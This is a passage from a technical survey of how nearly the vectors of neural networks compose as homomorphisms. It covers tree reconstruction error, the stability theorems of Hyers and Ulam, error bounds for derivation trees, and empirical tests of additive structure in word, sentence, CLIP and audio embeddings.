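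$$h_f(v)=h_B\big(f(h_A^{-1}(v))\big).$$

Here h_A encodes the inputs of f as vectors and h_B encodes its outputs. The operation decodes the input vector, applies f and encodes the result.

The proof is correct, but the construction is the lookup table from the vacuity argument, so it would work just as well with random vectors. The vectors also don't resemble learned ones, because all basis vectors are equally far apart, so one cat's vector is no closer to another cat's than to a bicycle's. Quigley accepts that the logical model determines all the correspondences and that the geometry adds nothing.

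The paper also shows that logical words can be matrices. "Not" is the matrix that swaps the two numbers of a truth value, and "and" is a 2×4 matrix that acts on the tensor product of two truth values. Requiring linearity excludes nothing here, because a linear map can send basis vectors anywhere. Quigley's 2026 paper restates the theorem as a fact about spaces with one basis vector per element, and distinguishes this encoding from learned word vectors.

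Linearity can rule out an operator when the vectors it acts on are linearly dependent. Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Bob, and we represent a predicate by listing its truth values for both. The vectors for "only Ann sleeps" and "only Bob sleeps" then have the same sum as those for "both sleep" and "neither sleeps". A linear operator for "someone" would have to give each pair outputs with the same sum, but the first pair should give true and true, and the second true and false. Giving each predicate its own basis vector would avoid this problem, but with 20 people that takes over a million dimensions. Quigley instead adds up the truth values and then applies a nonlinear threshold.

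Quigley (2026), in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*, applies the same reasoning to learned vectors. An exact readout is a single linear map for a predicate, possibly with a constant added, that turns each entity's vector into the correct truth value. Quigley proves that it exists only if every equation between the entity vectors also holds for the truth values. For example, take a published writer, an unpublished writer, a published non-writer and an unpublished non-writer, whose vectors satisfy

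$$h_1+h_4=h_2+h_3.$$

The truth values of "writes" (1, 1, 0, 0) and "is published" (1, 0, 1, 0) both satisfy the equation. Those of "is a published writer" (1, 0, 0, 0) would require 1 = 0, so no linear readout can give that predicate directly. We can still read off the first two predicates and combine them with the matrix for "and".

Quigley then tested GloVe and word2vec, two older sets of 300-dimensional word vectors learned from text. One group of predicates came from features that people had listed for 532 everyday words, and another came from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into categories. An exact readout for all the predicates needs at most 165 dimensions, so 300 were enough, but no predicate had an exact readout in either set of vectors. This is unsurprising, since the vectors weren't trained to satisfy exact equations.

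On an error scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than a constant guess, the median was just over 0.5 for the listed features and almost 0.9 for WordNet. Random vectors would give about 0.66 and 0.97, so the learned vectors are better, though not by much for WordNet. The learned vectors did much better on an easier test that only required true cases to score higher than false ones. On words left out of the fitting, this happened about 95% of the time. Quigley could also train the vectors until the readouts were exact, so the original failure came from how GloVe and word2vec learned their vectors, not from the vectors' size.

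### What a low error is worth

Random vectors reach 0.66 on the listed features because a readout with 301 adjustable numbers can fit many of the 532 truth values by luck. With 301 words or fewer, the readout would normally fit all of them exactly. Composition operators with enough adjustable numbers can also fit their data by luck.

Suppose a network represents each of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes as a vector of 300 numbers, so the data contain 30,000 numbers. We fit vectors for the shapes, vectors or matrices for the colours, and any parameters of the operator.

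| Operator | Numbers to fit | Can it fit any 100 vectors exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6,000 | No |
| Elementwise product | 6,000 | No |
| A matrix for each colour | 903,000 | Yes |
| General bilinear map | 27,006,000 | Yes |
| Small network with 100 hidden units | 96,100 | Yes |

A matrix for each colour always fits exactly because we can choose ten independent shape vectors, and a matrix can map ten independent vectors to any ten vectors. It would fit the scrambled network, with "blue circle" and "blue square" swapped, just as well as the original. So we learn nothing about how the network represents colour and shape from zero error in the last three rows, but we do from an error close to zero under addition, because most sets of 100 vectors are far from satisfying the 81 conditions that addition imposes.

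The operator Ax + By does no better than addition here. Colours always come first and shapes second, so the fitted colour vectors can absorb A and the fitted shape vectors can absorb B. The matrices matter only when the same word can appear in both positions, or in deeper trees.

A restricted operator can also miss real regularity. If a network multiplies colour and shape vectors elementwise, it combines them in a perfectly regular way, but the error can still be large if we model the combination as addition. A richer operator would capture the regularity, but it might also fit vectors that have none. Andreas suggests taking the methods that language researchers use to learn composition operators, fitting them to another model's vectors, and treating the remaining error as a measure of compositionality. To interpret that error, we need to know how well the same operator fits scrambled vectors,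 or how well it predicts combinations left out of the fitting.

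## How is an approximate homomorphism defined, and how does its error grow?

To compare the error on a network's vectors with the error on scrambled ones, we have to make the same choices when computing both. These choices include the operator class, the distance between vectors, the expressions to test and their weights, whether to report the average error or the worst, and where the vectors of the parts come from.

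These choices can change the result a great deal. In the earlier case, where 99 phrases fit exactly and one idiom missed by 5, the average error was 0.05 and the worst was 5. The average would also be 0.05 if all 100 phrases missed by 0.05, but the average squared distance would be 0.0025 instead of 0.25. If we weighted phrases by frequency and the idiom made up half of the tested text, the average error would be 2.5.

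### Checking one step at a time

The one-step error of an expression is the distance δ between its vector and the result of applying the operator to the vectors of its immediate parts:

$$\delta\big(v(F(a,b)),\;G(v(a),v(b))\big).$$

An and Du average this over pairs of expressions from the training data and call the result the homomorphism error:

$$HE=\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}\Big[\delta\big(v(F(a,b)),\;G(v(a),v(b))\big)\Big].$$

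Their δ is the mean squared difference between the numbers in the two vectors, and they compute it separately at each layer of the network. The operator for a connector such as "then" takes two inputs, and the operator for a modifier such as "twice" in "jump twice" takes one.

To avoid depending on one form of operator, they fit a linear map, a bilinear map and a small neural network, and average the three errors. This average is hard to interpret. If a network composes by adding vectors, the linear map has no error, but the average would still be above zero because a purely bilinear map cannot represent addition.

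A more serious problem is that An and Du take the vectors for "look" and "walk" from inside "look then walk" and define the vector of the whole as their average. A linear operator that receives both vectors can reach zero error just by averaging them, whatever the network has learned. Any remaining error comes from an imperfect fit of the operator. The modifier error avoids this problem if the operator receives only the vector for "jump", because it has to predict what "twice" contributes. But when An and Du use the modifier error as a training target, the operator receives the vectors for both words.

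Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, use the worst case instead of the average. They study networks that turn a text into a single vector, and ask how these networks represent a noun with a modifier. They distinguish five types of phrase, with examples such as "red car", "large ant", "electric car", "alleged thief" and "toy gun", and allow each type its own operator. A network is ε-compositional for a type if some operator G satisfies

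$$\|v(\text{modifier noun})-G(v(\text{modifier}),v(\text{noun}))\|\le\varepsilon$$

for every phrase of that type, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

A single phrase with a large error makes ε large. However, G can be any function, and in the proof of the first theorem it is a lookup table. We therefore need to restrict G to a smaller class of operators before we can use the definition to find which types a network handles well.

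### Fitting the primitives

Tree reconstruction error, or TRE, does not take the vectors of the parts from the network at all. Andreas computes it as follows.

1. Choose a distance and an operator, and find the derivation tree of every input.
2. Give each primitive an adjustable vector.
3. Build a predicted vector for each tree by applying the operator from the bottom up.
4. Adjust the primitive vectors until the total distance between the predicted vectors and the network's vectors is as small as possible.

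The distance that remains for an input x is its TRE, and the TRE of a data set is the average over its inputs. In symbols, if v̂ is the map built from the fitted primitives,

$$\mathrm{TRE}(x)=\delta\big(v(x),\hat v(x)\big).$$

If the operator has parameters of its own, such as the entries of a matrix, we fit them in the same step. Andreas usually does the fitting by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the total.

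As a small example, let "red" be (0, 2), "blue" (0, 0), "circle" (1, 0) and "square" (3, 0). Adding each color to each shape gives four phrase vectors with a TRE of zero. We then move "blue square" from (3, 0) to (3, 0.8) and fit the words again.

| | Network | Fit A | Error | Fit B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 | (1, 1.8) | 0.2 |
| red square | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 0 | (3, 2.2) | 0.2 |
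| blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| blue square | (3, 0.8) | (3, 0) | 0.8 | (3, 0.6) | 0.2 |

Fit A keeps the old word vectors. Fit B changes "red" to (0, 1.6), "circle" to (1, 0.2) and "square" to (3, 0.6). Both have a total error of 0.8, which is the minimum because, as before, an additive fit must give "red circle" and "blue square" the same sum as the other two phrases. The network's vectors for the two pairs sum to (4, 2.8) and (4, 2), which are 0.8 apart, so the four errors must total at least 0.8. Averaged over the four phrases, this gives the data set a TRE of 0.2. The same calculation gives the 0.1 for the earlier coloured shapes and the 1.05 for their scrambled version.

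The TRE of a single phrase is less certain. "Blue square" has a TRE of 0.8 in fit A and 0.2 in fit B, because four phrases are too few to identify which one causes the error. Adding a third colour and a third shape gives nine phrases. If the other eight fit exactly, the best fit assigns the whole error to "blue square", whereas minimising squared distances would spread some of it over the other eight.

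The choice of distance can also weaken the measure. Andreas requires a distance that is zero only between identical vectors, but two of the experiments use cosine distance. Cosine distance compares only the directions of vectors, so the distance between (1, 2) and (2, 4) is zero. A TRE of zero then guarantees only that the predicted vectors point in the right directions.

### When the words never occur alone

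Andreas remarks that TRE is zero for every input exactly when the homomorphism equation v(x) = G(v(a), v(b)) holds whenever x, a and b are inputs and x is built from a and b. The proof of one direction sets the fitted map equal to the network's own map, which requires the network to have a vector for every part.

No word occurs alone in the table, so the equation has no cases to check and holds trivially, yet the TRE is 0.2. Including the single words in the data is not always enough, because a three-word phrase may contain a two-word phrase that is missing. The remark is correct if the data include every part of every expression and give each derivation tree only one vector. We could also read the equation as requiring only that some word vectors reproduce the phrases, which is how Andreas explains the idea informally, but then the remark adds little to the definition of TRE.

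This matters in practice because a network may treat a word differently when it appears alone than when it appears in a phrase. Suppose the four phrases are exactly additive, but the network adds (0, 5) to the vector of any word it processes alone. The fitted word vectors still reproduce every phrase vector, so the TRE is zero. If we add the network's own word vectors instead, the one-step error is 10 for every phrase. The phrases therefore have a regular structure, but the network does not build them by adding the vectors it gives to single words.

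### How the errors add up

Small one-step errors may still accumulate in a long expression. To see how fast, we start with the network's own vectors for the primitives and build up a prediction v̂ for the whole tree. The whole-tree error is the distance between v̂ and the network's vector for that tree, and it is zero for a primitive. We derived the bounds below ourselves, using only the triangle inequality, the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

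Suppose every one-step error is at most ε. We also need to know how strongly the operator amplifies errors in its inputs, so let L be a number for which

$$\|G(x,y)-G(x',y')\|\le L\big(\|x-x'\|+\|y-y'\|\big).$$

Addition has L = 1 and averaging has L = ½. For an operator Ax + By, L is the largest factor by which either matrix can stretch a vector. No single L works for the elementwise product on all vectors, but L = 3 works if every entry has absolute value at most 3.

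To get from the network's vector for F(a, b) to the predicted one, we can go by way of G(v(a), v(b)). The first part of the route is the one-step error, at most ε. The second part is the difference between applying G to the network's vectors and applying it to the predicted ones, which is at most L times the sum of the whole-tree errors of a and b. If e(k) is the bound for trees of depth k, then

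$$e(k+1)\le\varepsilon+2L\,e(k),\qquad e(0)=0.$$

For addition, the error bounds at depths one, two and three are ε, 3ε and 7ε, and the bound at depth k is (2ᵏ − 1)ε. For averaging, the first three bounds are ε, 2ε and 3ε. If L is below ½, the error is at most ε/(1 − 2L) at any depth.

A tree of depth three can have eight words, or only four if each step adds one word to the existing phrase. The recursion assumes the full eight-word tree, so calculating the error bound node by node gives a tighter result for the four-word tree.

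| | Four words, added one at a time | Eight words, joined in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3ε | 7ε |
| Averaging | 1.75ε | 3ε |

Under addition, each combination contributes at most ε, so a tree with n words has an error of at most (n − 1)ε, whatever its shape. The error reaches this bound if all the one-step errors have size ε and point in the same direction. If they are independent and average to zero, the total typically grows with the square root of the number of combinations, so 100 combinations give an error of about 10ε instead of 100ε.

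The bounds require a limit on the error at every node of the tree. An and Du's average error over the training data does not provide that limit for longer expressions, because a network could have small errors on most training phrases but large errors on the few that long sentences use repeatedly.

In the other direction there is no accumulation. If the whole-tree errors of an expression and its two immediate parts are all at most w, the same detour in reverse gives

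$$\|v(F(a,b))-G(v(a),v(b))\|\le w+2Lw.$$

The one-step error is thus at most 3w for addition and 2w for averaging, at any depth. This also holds when we fit the primitives, as in TRE. A small worst-case TRE over an expression and its parts therefore guarantees a small one-step error. The converse holds only in shallow trees or with an operator that damps errors.

### Is there an exact homomorphism nearby?

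Fitting the primitives can remove some of the accumulated error. Suppose a network represents a sum of n words by its value plus (n − 1)ε. If we compose by addition, each step is off by ε, and the error over the whole tree is (n − 1)ε. But if we raise the number for every word by ε, the prediction becomes the value plus nε, which is only ε too high for any sum. The network's map is therefore close to an exact homomorphism, but one built from the adjusted word vectors rather than the network's own.

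The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked in 1940 whether this always happens for maps between groups, where a group is a set with an associative, reversible operation. If a map nearly satisfies the homomorphism equation, is it close to one that satisfies it exactly? Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability* gives the partial answer that D. H. Hyers found a year later. Let f be a map between Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a notion of length and no missing limits. The space of lists of 300 numbers is an example. If

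$$\|f(x+y)-f(x)-f(y)\|\le\varepsilon$$

for all x and y, then exactly one additive map stays within ε of f everywhere. The bound is the same for every input, however many terms we add to reach it.

Hyers constructed the additive map by doubling:

$$a(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{f(2^n x)}{2^n}.$$

f(2x) is within ε of 2f(x), so f(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of f(x). The next doubling changes the result by at most ε/4, the one after by at most ε/8, and the changes total at most ε. The limit of f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ is additive because applying the original inequality to 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy and dividing by 2ⁿ leaves an error of at most ε/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

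The theorem also holds for whole numbers. Páles (2001), in *Hyers–Ulam stability of the Cauchy functional equation on square-symmetric groupoids*, traces that case to a problem in a 1925 book by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Let f(x) be 1.4x rounded to the nearest whole number. The equation fails because f(1) = 1 but f(2) = 3, though the error is never more than 1 for any pair of inputs. The doubling formula for x = 1 gives 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.375, 1.375, 1.40625 and so on, approaching 1.4. The map 1.4x is never more than 0.4 away from f. Adding up a million copies of f(1) would instead give 1,000,000 for f(1,000,000), which is 400,000 too low.

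The error may even grow with the inputs. The mathematician Themistocles Rassias showed that an additive map is still close if the error grows no faster than the inputs' lengths raised to a fixed power less than one. The distance to the additive map can then grow at the same rate, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

### Why trees are different

The inputs to a meaning map are expressions, which need not behave like numbers or vectors. Grabiec (1996) states Hyers's theorem for any set of inputs with a commutative and associative operation. This version covers the language of sums if a network's vector for a sum depends only on the sum's value. It doesn't cover derivation trees, because F(a, b) and F(b, a) are different trees, and so are the two ways of bracketing three words.

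The step that breaks is the doubling. Hyers's proof needs the double of a combination to equal the combination of the doubles:

$$(x+y)+(x+y)=(x+x)+(y+y).$$

Páles calls an operation with this property square-symmetric and extends the theorem to many such operations. For example, if the operation on inputs is square-symmetric, the operation on vectors is ax + by + c for numbers a and b, and |a + b| > 1, then an exact homomorphism lies within ε/(|a + b| − 1) of the approximate one. For x + 2y, this bound is ε/2. The theorem does not cover averaging, where a + b = 1. For trees, the two sides of the equation are F(F(x, y), F(x, y)) and F(F(x, x), F(y, y)), which are different trees unless x and y are the same.

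The failure of the proof doesn't show that the result is false. *An Example of a Stable Functional Equation* (Kaiser and Páles, 2005) gives an equation whose approximate solutions always lie near exact ones, even though Hyers's method fails to find the exact ones. But there is a counterexample for trees, and an even simpler one for strings.

For strings of the letters a and b, let f count the places where an a comes directly before a b. When we join two strings, the count is the sum of their counts, plus one if the join creates a new "ab", so the one-step error under addition is at most 1. An additive map assigns a number to each letter and adds them up. It can stay close to f on "abababab…", which contains as many "ab"s as a's, only if the two numbers sum to 1. But then it gives 1,000 to a string of a thousand a's followed by a thousand b's, which contains only one "ab". Longer strings of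 this form make the gap arbitrarily large.

The same thing can happen with groups. *On Ulam stability* (2010) calls a map from a group to the real numbers a quasimorphism if its one-step errors under addition are bounded. Some quasimorphisms are far from every homomorphism. Toborg and Volkmann (2017), in *On Stability of the Cauchy Functional Equation in Groupoids*, credit Gian Luigi Forti with showing that Hyers's result fails for the free group with two generators, whose elements are strings of two letters and their inverses.

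For trees, the order of the words can stay the same and only the bracketing change. In this construction, which is also our own, the map adds the numbers for the two parts and then makes a small adjustment. It adds ε if only the left part is complex, subtracts ε if only the right part is complex, and otherwise adds nothing. Each one-step error is at most ε. With four words, the two extreme trees are

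```
((a b) c) d        a + b + c + d + 2ε
a (b (c d))        a + b + c + d − 2ε
```

An additive map gives both trees the same number, because they have the same words. The two numbers in the diagram are 4ε apart, so the additive map must be off by at least 2ε on one of them. With n words, the innermost combination adds nothing and each of the other n − 2 adds or subtracts ε, so the worst-case error of any additive map is at least (n − 2)ε, whatever values it gives the words.

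We can check this with a theorem of Toborg and Volkmann that applies to any set with a binary operation, including trees. It states that an additive map lies within ε of f exactly when Hyers's doubling formula produces an additive map. Joining a tree to itself combines either two words or two complex parts, so f makes no adjustment and the tree's number exactly doubles. The formula therefore returns f itself, which is not additive.

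We therefore cannot infer from an average one-step error how well a network's vectors for long sentences match any fixed set of word vectors. The match depends on whether the errors vary systematically with tree shape, as they might well do in a network that reads from left to right. Such errors may also be regular enough for a richer operator to capture, since one that could recognise single words from their vectors could make the adjustments itself and reproduce this map exactly.

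### Correcting errors by rounding

If the correct vectors belong to a known list of codewords, we can remove small errors by rounding each vector to the nearest codeword. Let the gap be the smallest distance between two different codewords. A vector less than half the gap from the correct codeword is more than half the gap from every other one, so rounding gives the correct codeword. Rounding therefore turns an approximate homomorphism into an exact one when the exact vectors of all the trees are codewords and every whole-tree error is below half the gap.

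In the language of sums, the codewords can be the whole numbers, with a gap of 1. If each addition is off by at most 0.1 and the system rounds only at the end, a sum of five words is off by at most 0.4 and rounds correctly, but a sum of six words may be off by 0.5 and round to the wrong number. A system that rounds after every addition does not have this limit, because each rounding removes the error before the next addition. Testing only a network's final answers would not reveal whether it rounds after every addition or only at the end.

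Averaging reduces the errors, but it reduces the gap between meanings even more, so the guarantee for rounding requires a smaller ε than with addition. For eight words joined in pairs, the error bound was 7ε for addition and 3ε for averaging. The gap is 1 for addition but ⅛ for averaging, because the average of eight whole numbers is a multiple of ⅛. Rounding is therefore guaranteed to work if ε is below 1/14 for addition, or below 1/48 for averaging.

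A network whose vectors have fixed dimension and bounded length cannot keep a fixed gap between infinitely many codewords, because a bounded region holds only finitely many points that are at least a given distance apart. If every expression has its own meaning, some expressions will eventually have vectors too close to tell apart at a given level of error. The odd-or-even map avoids this because it needs only two codewords, however long the sums become.

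### Distances between trees

A small TRE also limits how far apart the vectors of similar expressions can be. Andreas measures the difference between two derivation trees by tree edit distance. Exchanging one primitive for another costs 1, and removing a part costs as much as the number of primitives in it. "Red circle" is at distance 1 from "red square" and 2 from "blue square". (The printed definition assigns 1 to identical primitives and 0 to different ones, but the proof uses the sensible version.)

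Suppose every input has a TRE of at most ε, and write Δ for the edit distance. Then

$$\delta\big(v(x),v(x')\big)\le\Delta(x,x')+2\varepsilon,$$

provided the vectors meet three conditions. Any two fitted primitives must be at most 1 apart, each must be at most 1 from the operator's identity element (zero, for addition), and the operator must satisfy the inequality for L with L = 1. Exchanging a primitive then moves the predicted vector by at most 1, and each of the two network vectors is within ε of its prediction.

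The four phrases from the table meet these conditions if we divide all the vectors by 4. Fit B then has ε = 0.05. The bound allows "red circle" and "red square" to be up to 1.1 apart, and they are 0.5 apart. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which cosine distance does not satisfy, so the bound does not apply to the experiments that use cosine distance.

Topographic similarity, which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced in 2006, is the correlation between tree distance and vector distance over pairs of inputs. It is high if similar trees tend to have similar vectors and different trees tend to have different ones. Andreas's bound does not guarantee high topographic similarity, because it does not limit how close the vectors of different trees can be. For example, representing sums by their values gives a TRE of zero. But "two plus three" and "one plus four" have an edit distance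 of 2 and the same value, while "two plus three" and "two plus nine" have an edit distance of 1 and values 6 apart.

Topographic similarity can also be perfect when TRE is not small. Consider these four vectors:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, ½) | (0, 1, −½) |
| blue | (0, −1, −½) | (−1, 0, ½) |

Any two phrases that share a word are about 1.73 apart, and any two that share none are 2 apart, so the correlation between vector distance and edit distance is exactly 1. But the third number in each vector is ½ for "red circle" and "blue square" and −½ for the other two, and no sum of a colour vector and a shape vector can produce that pattern. Under addition the TRE is 0.5, nearly half the distance of each vector from the centre of the four.

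## How nearly homomorphic are the representations of trained networks?

Most of the vectors so far were invented. Andreas measured errors for real ones by applying TRE to phrases and to an image classifier. He used addition as the operator and cosine distance in both cases.

Andreas trained fastText, a program that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, on 250 million words of news text and gave two-word phrases their own vectors. In an earlier study, people had rated noun compounds from 0 to 5 for compositionality, putting "gravy train" low and "graduate student" high. The rank correlation between TRE and these ratings was −0.34, so people tended to rate phrases with larger errors as less compositional. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest.

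The image classifier received two pictures of handwritten digits that shared a concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and had to decide whether a third picture matched it. Andreas fitted attribute vectors to the classifier's concept vectors throughout training. TRE started low, rose and then fell, and so did the mutual information between vectors and images, which measures how much information a vector carries about its input. Over ten training runs, the correlation between TRE and mutual information was 0.70, or 0.71 in the second half of training alone. Andreas suggests that the network may compress its input by finding a compositional code. But a network that gives every input the same vector also has a TRE of zero here, so TRE can fall because the vectors lose information as well as because they gain structure. A comparison with shuffled attributes would have helped to distinguish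 these explanations.

### Language models and CLIP before 2025

In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) studied language models instead of word vectors. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, and split each into its two immediate parts. They ran each phrase and both its parts through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and tried to predict the phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. Their affine operator multiplies each part's vector by a single number, then adds the results and a constant term. They tested it on phrases they had not used to fit it.

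The raw results look almost perfect. For one kind of RoBERTa vector, the predicted and actual vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. But copying the left part and ignoring the right gives 0.9985, because nearly all of these vectors point the same way. Liu and Neubig therefore divide the cosine distance to the correct phrase by the distance to a random one. For vectors averaged over all the words in a phrase, the ratios are:

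| | Copy left part | Copy right part | Addition | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| DeBERTa | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The affine operator fits best, but for BERT it is only slightly better than copying the right part, probably because the right part often contains most of the phrase. One example joins "of" to the nine words "two perilous day spent among the planters of Attakapas", and an average over ten words can't differ much from an average over nine of them. For these averaged vectors, the fit also improves with phrase length, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 in the three models reported. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that the network combines both parts.

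Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. They controlled for frequency because frequent phrases tend to get higher compositionality ratings in older data sets, including the one Andreas used, so part of Andreas's correlation may reflect frequency. On the new phrases, the best correlation between model scores and human ratings was 0.19, for RoBERTa, and several were close to zero. When an idiom and its matched phrase differed in human ratings, the best model identified the idiom about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

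Liu and Neubig are inclined to read the result as a sign that these networks treat idioms too literally. But their operator uses the same two weights for every phrase, from "the way" to whole clauses, so it may also miss regular composition that varies with the type of phrase.

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied CLIP, a network that maps texts and images into one vector space and gives matching pairs a high inner product. They point out that the additive fit with the smallest squared error can be computed from averages alone. The vector for a word such as "red" is the average vector of all phrases containing it, minus the average vector of all phrases. The prediction for a phrase is the overall average plus the vectors for its words. For the earlier table with "blue square" at (3, 0.8), this gives fit B.

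CLIP exponentiates inner products to get probabilities, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. Trager and colleagues prove that phrase vectors are exactly additive if and only if the model's probabilities make attribute and object independent given the image.

One test of the approximation was to classify images by attribute and object. On the MIT-States data set, CLIP normally compares each image with 28,175 phrase vectors. With sums of fitted vectors, it needs only 360 vectors. The fitted vectors gave both labels correctly for 11.5% of images, compared with 7.7% for the full phrases and 10.0% for CLIP's own vectors for the separate words. On a data set of shoes, the fitted vectors did worse than the full phrases, 10.8% against 12.4%.

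These accuracies don't measure the size of the additive error. Trager and colleagues also prove that if an image's best attribute is the same for every object, and its best object is the same for every attribute, the additive approximation gives the same labels as the original vectors, even if the two sets of vectors are far apart. They also fitted the approximation using every phrase in the test. The approximation can remove exceptional meanings. When an image generator was given "a photo of a green house", "house" changed the meaning of "green". When they replaced the phrase's vector with a sum of fitted vectors, the generator produced a house coloured green, because "green" now had its average meaning over several objects.

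### Compound words in newer embedding models

Embedding models are trained specifically to give a text a single useful vector. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested such models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, with BERT for comparison, on 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". They tried six operators for predicting a compound's vector from the model's vectors for its parts. The simplest was addition, and the most successful was ridge regression, which fits a full linear map from both part vectors to the compound's vector.

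| | Addition | Ridge regression | Elementwise product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | −0.038 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | −0.042 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.001 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | −0.610 |

The numbers are average cosine similarities between predicted and actual vectors. Nagar and colleagues say that addition does almost as well as any other operator, since its average over the three newer models is 89% of ridge regression's. The gap is larger when measured by average cosine distance, which is 0.23 for addition and 0.13 for ridge regression, so ridge regression removes about 40% of the error. A small neural network did no better than ridge regression on any of the four models.

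BERT has the highest similarity under addition but the weakest evidence of composition, because random pairs of compounds also have similar vectors in BERT. Under addition, BERT scores 0.29 and the other models about 0.82 on a scale from 0, where the similarities for predictions and for random pairs have the same distribution, to 1, where the two distributions differ as much as possible.

Random pairs are an easy baseline, however, since the vector for "bookstore" could be closer to "book" plus "store" than to "seashell" merely by resembling "store". In a second experiment, Nagar and colleagues compared the vectors of phrases such as "red ball" with the sum of the word vectors and with each word vector alone. In the Google and Mistral models, the sum was clearly closer to the phrase than either word, and almost as close as "red-colored ball". Some of this advantage is geometric. If "red"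 and "ball" each have a similarity of 0.6 to the phrase and 0.2 to each other, and all the vectors have length one, their sum has a similarity of 0.77 to the phrase. The result still suggests that both words contribute to the phrase's vector, which Liu and Neubig's ratios could not show.

Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough". With Mistral's vectors, addition gave 0.862 for these and 0.854 for real compounds. They conclude that compositionality comes from the networks' architecture rather than training. But they did not test an untrained network, and a trained network can apply what it has learned to new words. The real compounds include "hotdog" and "dumbbell", so it is a little surprising that they fit almost as well as the invented ones, which have no idiomatic meaning to learn.

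### Predicting combinations left out of the fit

An additive fit can also predict the vector of a combination left out of the fit. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested this on 2,458 requests to digital assistants. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the concepts location, theater name and genre. The data contain 47 concepts in 90 combinations. Guo and colleagues averaged the sentence vectors for each combination. They then predicted each average by fitting concept vectors to the other 89 averages and adding the vectors for the combination's concepts. As a baseline, they repeated this with the concept labels shuffled.

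| | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Ratio of distances | Correct one in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.44 | 59% |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.44 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.35 | 52% |

We calculated the ratio from their averages by dividing the distance with true labels by the distance with shuffled labels. Llama 2 has the highest cosine and the lowest ratio, but it also has the smallest difference between cosines and the worst retrieval. Which model is the most additive therefore depends on the scale we choose.

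The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' claims about layers and training. In SBERT, the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78 at the last layer, which they describe as an abrupt drop in compositionality. But the shuffled cosine also falls, from 0.83 to 0.49. The distance ratio rises only from 0.34 to 0.44, and the share of correct combinations in the top five falls from 62% to 59%. Compositionality does decline, but most of the change in cosine comes from the vectors spreading out in general.

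For BERT, they report that compositionality increases steadily with training. Before training, the cosine is 0.988 with either true or shuffled labels, so a high cosine at that stage is not evidence of compositionality. After 20,000 steps there is a clear gap between true and shuffled labels, but by our calculation the distance ratio then stays around one half up to two million steps. The additive structure seems to appear early and then change little. The untrained network shows no gap, which is also evidence against the architecture alone producing this structure.

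These predictions are for averages of about 27 sentences each. Averaging removes much of the variation between sentences with the same concepts, so the vector of any one sentence may be much further from the sum. The test also ignores word order, since each combination is a set of concepts.

A shuffled baseline does not rule out that two combinations may have similar vectors because they share most of their concepts, even if the network does not combine concepts by addition, since shuffling destroys that similarity too. Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, therefore add a baseline based on label overlap. They either copy the vector of the known combination with the most similar labels or average known vectors, weighted by overlap, and report whichever does better.

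Xue and colleagues tested three audio networks. CLAP learned from sounds paired with text, while HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 learned from speech. The larger data set, FSD50K, has 39,680 usable clips in 1,289 combinations of sound labels. In each of 20 random splits, they left out about a fifth of the combinations and predicted their average vectors from sums of fitted source vectors. The errors below are relative to the size of the actual vectors.

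| | Sum of sources | Shuffled labels | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| HuBERT | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

CLAP has the largest error of the three but is the only one for which addition beats both baselines. Its margin over label overlap is small but holds on all five of the study's measures. Cosine similarity, for example, is 0.67 for addition and 0.61 for overlap. Label overlap alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement over shuffled labels. We don't know how much of Guo and colleagues' result would remain after the same comparison.

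The operator may partly explain the speech networks' results. HuBERT's vectors are so similar that even shuffled labels give a cosine of 0.96, which suggests that they share a large component. The fit on FSD50K has no constant term to represent this component, so the source vectors have to supply it, and two sources will supply less of it than five. On the second data set, CHiME-Home, Xue and colleagues subtracted the average vector before fitting. HuBERT's error was then 0.13, but it was also 0.13 with shuffled labels and 0.14 with label overlap, so addition still had no clear advantage. Addition did better with CLAP, where the error was 0.46, compared with 0.54 for shuffled labels and 0.52 for label overlap. However, the CHiME-Home test has only 66 combinations and leaves out about 13 of them at a time.

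### Additive structure in image encoders

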